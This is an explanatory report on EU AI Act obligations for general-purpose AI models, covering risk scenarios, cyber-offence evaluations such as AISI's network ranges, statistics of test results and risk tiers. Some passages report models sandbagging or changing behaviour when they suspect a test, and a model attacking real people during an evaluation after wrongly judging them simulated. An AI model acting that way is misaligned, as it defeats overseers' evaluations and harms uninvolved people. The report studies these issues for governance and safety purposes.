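Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They found that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

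Article 55 sets no testing period and no method for turning a test score into an estimate of harm. The Code, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, supplies much of this detail. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The provider must finish the assessment before placing the model on the market.

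Lighter tests, often automated, continue throughout the model's life. The provider decides in advance what will trigger them, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving more users access. If the results are worrying, the provider must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

### Finding the risks and writing scenarios

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Code's method of identifying risks as a "two-track approach". One track covers the four specified risks, including cyber offence, and in the other the provider searches for further systemic risks.

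The provider first compiles a wide list of possible risks, drawing on published research, incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. The Code's preamble adds that providers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research.

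For each systemic risk, the provider then develops scenarios of how the harm might occur. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, but gives no figures. In a scenario for cyber offence, a small criminal group with modest skills might use the model to break into a hospital's network through an unrepaired flaw in its remote-access software. The group finds the servers that hold patient records, disables the backups, encrypts everything and demands a ransom. The hospital postpones operations and sends ambulances elsewhere. Since many hospitals use the same software, the group repeats the attack in several countries.

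Writing the scenario down shows what the provider needs to find out, which is whether the model can find that sort of flaw, whether it can get from the first computer to the servers, and how much the group would have managed without it. It doesn't show that the scenario could happen. A scenario that said only "a cyberattack on health care" would be almost impossible to test. The choice of attacker also matters, because a provider that imagines only amateurs may never find out what professionals could do with its model.

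### Analysing the hospital attack

The Code divides the analysis into five parts, which can overlap and which the provider may have to repeat as it learns more.

The provider gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for example from scientific literature, incident databases, expert interviews and studies of what rival models can do. For the hospital scenario, it would want to know how often criminals already attack hospitals, how they get in, how long hospitals take to recover, and how much help attackers can already get from older models and ordinary hacking tools. This gives the provider a baseline for judging how much its own model adds to the risk.

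Model evaluations provide evidence about this particular model, and some kinds are much more informative than others. A set of questions about network security measures knowledge that an attacker could also get from a textbook. Testers learn more by giving the model a practice network that resembles a hospital's, with invented patient records, and seeing how far it gets. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not, so it measures how much the model would help a criminal. Some of the testing must also be open-ended, to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. If testers discovered that the model gets in through the company that maintains the hospital's scanners, for instance, the provider would have to revise its scenario.

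Risk modelling connects these results to the harm. The provider sets out the stages that lead from the model to the harm and works out what has to happen at each one. The figures below are invented, and each percentage is the chance of completing a stage once the earlier ones are complete.

| Stage of the attack | Without the new model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the hospital's network | 20% | 40% |
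| Reach the servers that hold patient records | 30% | 60% |
| Disable the backups and encrypt the records | 50% | 50% |
| Complete the whole attack | 3% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. The model doubles the attackers' chances at two stages, which makes a complete attack four times as likely. The table also shows that a defence would help most at the last stage. If hospitals kept backups that no intruder could reach, that stage would become much harder with or without the model.

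The provider must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose groups like this one try to attack EU hospitals 200 times a year and each successful attack costs €10 million. Without the model, there would be 200 × 3% = 6 successful attacks a year, costing €60 million. With it, there would be 24, costing €240 million. The model would add 18 successful attacks and €180 million in costs a year.

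Testers can use the practice network to measure how often the model completes each stage, but the number of attempts has to come from incident records, and it may rise once attacks become easier. If attempts doubled to 400, there would be 48 successful attacks a year. The €10 million is also a poor measure of severity if patients die because an ambulance had to go to a more distant hospital.

The Code doesn't require numerical estimates. A provider can call a risk "moderate" or "critical", or rate it as unlikely but high in impact. This avoids false precision but makes the estimate harder to check. The AI Office can dispute a specific assumption, such as 200 attempts a year, but it can do little with "moderate" unless the provider explains how it chose that rating. The provider later compares its findings with risk tiers it set in advance, leaving a safety margin for error.

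Once the model is on the market, the provider monitors it. The Code's suggested methods include feedback from users, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving records of use, and searches of public forums and known malware. For the hospital scenario, these might show that criminals have found a way round the model's safeguards, or that attempts have doubled. Monitoring will still leave gaps, because a hospital may have no way of knowing which model its attackers used, if any, and a provider that lets people download its model can't see what they do with it.

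Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to its version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the evaluators must be able to see that reasoning. The provider may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. The provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Independent testing is a valuable check because outsiders may think of attacks that the provider's staff left out of their scenarios.

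### What counts as good evidence

Appendix 3 of the Code contains the conditions for evaluations in a full assessment. These must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the setting of the test. It depends partly on the number of attempts. Suppose the model fails all ten of its attempts to break into the practice network. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten in about one such test out of 20. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the corresponding success rate is only 3%. Evaluators can also improve internal validity by keeping the test material out of the training data and by reading the record of what the model did, since it may have failed only because of a bug in the test software.

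External validity means the result is a good guide to what would happen outside the test. A practice network with no security staff may make the model look more dangerous than it is, while one without the old, unrepaired machines found in many real hospitals may make it look less dangerous. Providers can deal with this by testing in varied environments and documenting how those environments differ from the real world. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

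The provider must also draw out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. Its testers must be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario. If the attackers would give the model hacking tools, let it run all night and retry after each failure, the testers must do the same. They must also give the model the kinds of tools and supporting software it will have in ordinary use. If the model refuses every request, the test doesn't measure its skill, so testers may need a version without safeguards. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test.

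The scenario sets the standard for elicitation, so a provider that assumes weak attackers can meet that standard with weaker tests. The AI Office therefore has good reason to examine the scenarios before the scores.

The provider must test its safeguards separately. The more it relies on a filter to keep the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must check whether people can bypass that filter.

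The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The team also needs enough staff, computing power, access to the model and time. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period, including the time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. This is not a strict minimum, so a provider could justify less time, though more easily for a familiar automated test than for one on a newly built hospital network.

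Besides testing the model itself, the provider must have qualified independent external evaluators test it. "Independent" means that the evaluators do not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and that the provider does not control their conclusions. External testing is not required if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

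It is still unclear which evaluators are independent enough. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company plainly isn't, but one with a single paid contract is a harder case. In July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its current position may change.

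### Models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one

Companies often release several versions of a model, including smaller and cheaper ones, and investigating each from scratch would be wasteful. The Code therefore relaxes some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model".

The provider first needs a safe reference model, normally one that has already passed a full assessment and whose Model Report has been delivered to the AI Office. A model already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

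The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the provider can't reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario for it. Second, it scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the provider knows of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

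The comparison applies to each risk separately. A smaller model that is worse at hacking than its predecessor but better at persuading people might qualify for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation. For the risks where the model qualifies, the provider does not need external evaluators before or after release, but it must still identify the risks and run the quick tests. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

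The exemption has two weaknesses. The first is that a model from before July 2025 can be a reference even if it never went through the procedure, although this matters less as time passes, because a new frontier model will outscore anything that old. The second, which may last longer, is that the Code does not expressly prevent a provider from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next, so minor gains could add up to a major one. The provider must allow a wide margin for uncertainty in each comparison, but it does not have to compare the latest model with the first.

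### When the provider must repeat the assessment

A provider must carry out a new full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen if the model gains new tools or more computing time, people start using it differently, or researchers develop much better tests. A serious incident or near miss can also be enough, even if it involved another company's similar model. For instance, if criminals used a rival's similar model to attack a hospital, the provider might have to reassess its own.

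When the provider plans a change that undermines its earlier conclusions, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" amount of time. It can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

For its most capable models, the provider must also repeat the process at least every six months. It need not do so if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it at the top of the provider's range within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The exemption for unchanged models seems odd because attackers can find new uses for an old model, though the general rule may still require a new assessment if the provider learns of such uses.

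### The Code's legal status

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission maintains that it adds nothing to providers' obligations under the AI Act.

Article 55(2) of the Act gives codes of practice and harmonised standards different legal effects. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one receives a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must start by assuming that it has met the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a provider may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume it.

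Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Gardhouse and colleagues, among other recent legal writers, are therefore wrong to write that compliance with the Code provides one.

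The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also changed how the EU endorses these codes. The Commission can no longer approve one through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Under the new Article 56(6), it assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes its conclusion. In its assessment, it takes "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 55(2) still mentions an "approved" code, which now presumably means one the Commission has found adequate. The Commission and the Board had already confirmed the Code's adequacy in 2025, so the change made little practical difference to companies that had signed.

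Signing the Code has practical advantages. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now impose fines. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

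### Who signed, and what the others must do

Kroet (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that may never train a model with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". No Chinese developer is on the list.

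Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Kaplan has a point about the detail, because Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, 20-day tests or six-monthly updates. But the Act does require state-of-the-art evaluation and an assessment of systemic risks, and a provider could hardly do either well without some procedure of this kind.

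Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under Article 55. They must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Meta could therefore analyse the hospital attack with its own methods, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that they were adequate.

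A lack of independent testing may be the hardest gap to explain. The AI Office cites Article 55(1)(b) as a basis for involving external evaluators, but that provision only requires the provider to assess and mitigate the risks. A provider that relied entirely on its own staff could argue that it had met this duty, and the AI Office would have to explain why the provider's evidence was not good enough.

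## How offensive cyber capability is measured

The provider in the hospital example needed to know how often its model would complete each stage of an attack. Evaluators can test this in several ways, from written questions that a model answers in seconds to simulated company networks that can take it two days. The quick tests are practical to repeat on every new model, but they reveal much less about what an attacker could do with it.

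### Questions and puzzles

The simplest test is a list of questions. Some lists test what a model knows, such as how a type of encryption works. Others consist of harmful requests, and the evaluator records whether the model refuses them. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a percentage under a heading like "cyber", but a model that refuses every request may still know a great deal, and one that complies may give useless advice.

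Security puzzles test whether a model can carry out an attack. They usually follow the capture-the-flag format, in which testers hide a short piece of text (the flag) inside a deliberately flawed program or computer. The model shows that it has broken in by reporting the text, which leaves little room to dispute the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an expert-level set of these puzzles. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on this set, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

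Puzzle-based tests quickly become less informative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen the older flaws, or published solutions to them, in its training data. The newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores don't show how much each explanation accounts for the gap. Even so, 39% is worrying because many organisations may not have repaired such recent flaws.

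A puzzle tests one skill at a time, which can make two very different models look alike. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time both on isolated network-attack tasks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Sol succeeded 94% of the time on the first and 85% on the second.

Small differences like these can matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. With a 94% chance of success at every step, it completes the whole attack 0.94<sup>32</sup> ≈ 14% of the time. With a 99% chance, it completes the attack 72% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step and a puzzle score is not a step's chance of success. But it helps explain how Sol could do so well on puzzles and then fail completely on a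 harder kind of test.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Experts build it from computers and services with security flaws. In most of AISI's ranges, the flaws form a chain, so that each break-in makes the next one possible. The model has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover from its mistakes without human help.

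AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a small, weakly defended company network with a planted 32-step route. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten, and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

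AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Nobody planted a way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers did not know about, whereas a model that completes "The Last Ones" might have found the route intended by that range's designers.

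AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | |
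| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is the source for the times and costs. The five hours in the title is the length of the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. Both models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

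Some news coverage contrasted the five hours taken to pass the test with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those five months were spent building the range. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

### What the test conditions do to the result

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This makes sense in a test of skill, since anyone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could use that skill. But the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still gets through, but this isn't the share of attackers who would succeed, because a long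 attack requires the model to comply many times and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching the network and responding. The test therefore can't show whether a model would go unnoticed for 15 hours, keep its access while someone tried to remove it, or seriously damage a live network. Some of Irregular's puzzles test evasion (avoiding detection), the skill that matters most when defenders are present. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on these puzzles, barely above the older Sol's 51%.

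AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords or other credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they get into one from outside. In the invented hospital figures, attackers using the model had a 40% chance of getting in and a 12% chance of completing the whole attack. Even if the model always succeeded once inside, the chance of a complete attack would rise only to 40%. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

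Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because more time or better tools could only help them. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, where a security team might stop an attack that succeeded every time on an unmonitored network.

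The word "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI regards Zero Energy as a hardened target, and considers that its results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models the company's highest cyber rating. Both evaluators could be right about what they tested, so a regulator would have to compare the actual defences.

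### Why a failed test proves little

Suppose a model fails all 20 of its attempts at a range. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with the result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.14

So the model might still succeed 14% of the time. For an attacker who can keep trying, that is a good rate. It means about seven attempts per success on average, and if each cost $168, as the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra did, the bill would come to about $1,200. (A quick approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of runs, which gives 15% here.)

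By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true rate above about 78%, since 0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%, so the gap between the two models is much too large to be luck, even with so few runs. Claude Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten is less certain. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six of them nearly one time in five.

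These calculations account only for chance. If the model fails every time because its testers gave it a broken tool, another 100 runs would produce a lower and more misleading upper limit. The runs are also not fully independent if the same instructions lead the model to the same failed approach each time.

Better elicitation can raise the success rate itself. Suppose a model completes each stage of a three-stage attack 20% of the time. It completes the whole attack 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.8% of the time, so 20 runs would most likely show no success. If better tools and instructions raise the same model's rate at each stage to 60%, it completes the attack 22% of the time, and 20 failures in a row become very unlikely. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

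Limits on computing also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that models can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The change raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. AISI stopped each model at 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare, but an attacker with enough money could use more.

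### Models that suspect a test

Test results are harder to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Even when a model infers that it is probably being tested, it may not act differently.

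Anthropic looked for signs that such suspicions affect behaviour. It used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and counted the test transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. It objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changes in those cases, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results for this effect without that information.

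A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, do badly on purpose to hide its skill, or behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently carried out attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

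In tests of hacking skill, failures are usually less reliable evidence than successes, because a model can pretend to be unable to break into a network, while testers can check whether a break-in happened. Zero Energy's 23 successes are therefore good evidence of skill, whatever the models believed about their situation. They are weaker evidence of what the models would be willing to do outside a test.

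### Public grades and what they leave out

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public website that grades 18 models on the four risks specified in the Code, including cyber offence. It uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

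The researchers first give the model each item in its original form, but they leave these results out of the grade because the model may have seen public test items in training. They then vary the item in four ways, for example by rewording it or asking the model to reconsider its answer, and finally place it in a realistic work setting with invented documents and some pressure to comply. Two other AI models mark the responses to items that have no fixed right answer. These models agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the same harm. The figure was 92% for cyber items and 67% for manipulation items.

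The website can show a model's average score or its much lower worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |

The last three models look equally safe on average, but Llama's behaviour depends much more on how a request is worded. The worst case is a better guide to misuse than the average, since a criminal whose request fails can reword it and try again. Some of the drop from the average to the worst score is a statistical effect, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average, even if the variation is random.

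For cyber offence, the index gives OpenAI's models a B and Mistral's an F. The OpenAI models in the index include GPT-5.6 Sol but neither of the Astra models. These grades don't show that OpenAI's models pose less cyber risk, because the index mostly tests whether a model goes along with a harmful request. A weak model that agrees to everything can get an F and still be of little use to an intruder. Zero Energy instead tests whether a model can carry out an attack.

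Emmerson and colleagues partly deal with this by letting users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the combined score is:

*s*<sup>1 − *w*</sup> × (100 − *c*)<sup>*w*</sup>

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 70, while a weak one has scores of 50 and 20. With no weight on capability, the strong model scores higher, 90 to 50. With a capability weight of *w* = 0.5, the strong model scores √(90 × 30) ≈ 52 and the weak one scores √(50 × 80) ≈ 63, so the order reverses. The data don't determine the right weight. Because the capability score measures general ability, it would also miss a model that was unusually good at hacking.

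A grade also leaves out how many people use the model, whether its provider catches those who misuse it, and what criminals could already do without it. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, but some users may mistake it for one. In a survey of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

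### Helping people of different skill

Zero Energy shows what a model can do with no human help. Uplift studies measure what a person and a model can do together, which matters more for many attacks. Researchers recruit people with different levels of skill and set everyone the same tasks. Half of each skill group, chosen at random, gets the model, and the other half can use ordinary tools and the internet.

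In a hypothetical example, a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 20% and professionals' from 60% to 75%. Novices gain more, both in percentage points and in proportion. If 1,000 novices and 50 professionals each attempted one attack, the model would produce 180 extra successes among the novices and seven or eight among the professionals. The professionals might still do more of the extra damage if they chose bigger targets. A study that recruited only one group would miss the model's effect on the other, and a single average across both would hide the difference between them.

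The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned about the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" because it makes people more likely to find and exploit flaws on a large scale. The user's skill should matter less when a model needs no help. However, AISI's own experts set up the Zero Energy runs, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. That depends partly on whether someone has packaged the model in easy-to-use software, as has already happened with weaker models.

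### From capability to actual attacks

For much of 2026, tests provided far more evidence of offensive cyber capability than attacks did. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws that software makers were finding, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

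On 24 November, NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attacks it described, reported in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, were quite different from Zero Energy. Attackers were using ready-made hacking software, originally meant for testing a company's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The software worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but it was easy to detect. NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

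Records of real attacks provide evidence of harm that tests on a cyber range cannot, but they are incomplete. A count of detected attacks will underrepresent any quiet ones, which are harder to notice. Victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, though the company that runs it sometimes can. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes one case in which Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation where AI agents had done much of the work, including finding and exploiting flaws. But a company can only report misuse that it detects.

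The attacks NCSC described do not show whether the Astra models are causing harm. Many of the attackers had weaker models. An AISI analysis found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skill, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, anyone could download a model with Astra's skills by the middle of 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

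Defenders can use the same models. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. But a fix protects nobody until organisations install it. NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The UK government has been trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that this is partly because tests in artificial environments give "a limited understanding" of how the models perform in real use.

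A provider that estimates harm from a range result should therefore estimate what defenders will do. In the hospital example, the model raised the number of successful attacks from six a year to 24. Suppose the hospitals' software suppliers use the same model to find and repair flaws, and this cuts the attackers' chance of getting in from 40% to 15%. The chance of a complete attack is then 15% × 60% × 50% = 4.5%, or nine successful attacks a year. If the hospitals take six months to install the repairs, the first year's total is 16 or 17 successful attacks.

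## How a risk is judged acceptable

The AI Act sets no figure for how much harm is acceptable, so the provider is the first to decide whether an estimated 16 or 17 successful attacks a year is too many for it to release its model. Commitment 4 of the Code governs how it makes that decision.

### Tiers, written reasons and a margin for error

The provider records its limits in a Safety and Security Framework, a document that covers all its models. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the limits for each of the four specified risks must include risk tiers. A tier describes a level of capability, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. The provider may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of harm. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic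 risks, such as biased hiring, a provider can use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

A model that reaches a tier may still pose an acceptable risk, and so be released, once the safeguards for that tier are in place. The framework must outline these safeguards for each tier. By including a tier that the model has not reached, the provider plans for a more dangerous model before it has one.

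METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives an example of a measurable tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the cyber tier when, after testers have tried thoroughly to draw out its abilities, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the provider must be able to protect it from theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the provider must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking functions, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough for this tier.

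The provider must also explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that it is. It must do this for each risk and for all of them together, because a model could be just inside its limits on cyber offence, weapons and manipulation and still be too dangerous overall.

The judgement of whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin. The Code requires this margin to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment (for example, when somebody gives it better tools), that the tests may have missed some of its ability, and that attackers may get round the safeguards or switch them off. The Code doesn't fix the margin's size. One cautious approach is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when this can't be ruled out, as OpenAI has done under its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

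A provider may go on developing the model, put it on the market or use it only if the provider finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. In the meantime it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. In the Model Report, it gives the AI Office detailed reasons for going ahead and describes the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

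### One model, three limits

Another example, also with invented figures, concerns attacks that shut down an electricity supplier. Without the new model, criminals make 200 attempts a year and 1% succeed, which gives two serious incidents. With the model and no safeguards, attacks are easier, so criminals make 400 attempts and 1.5% succeed, which gives six. The model therefore adds four incidents a year and, at €50 million each, €200 million in annual losses.

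Safeguards that stop 75% of the added incidents leave one a year, and safeguards that stop 50% leave two. The table shows whether the risk is acceptable under three possible limits on the added yearly loss.

| Added incidents that the safeguards stop | Added incidents left | Added loss | Limit of €40 million | Limit of €75 million | Limit of €150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | €200 million | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
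| 50% | 2 | €100 million | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| 75% | 1 | €50 million | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

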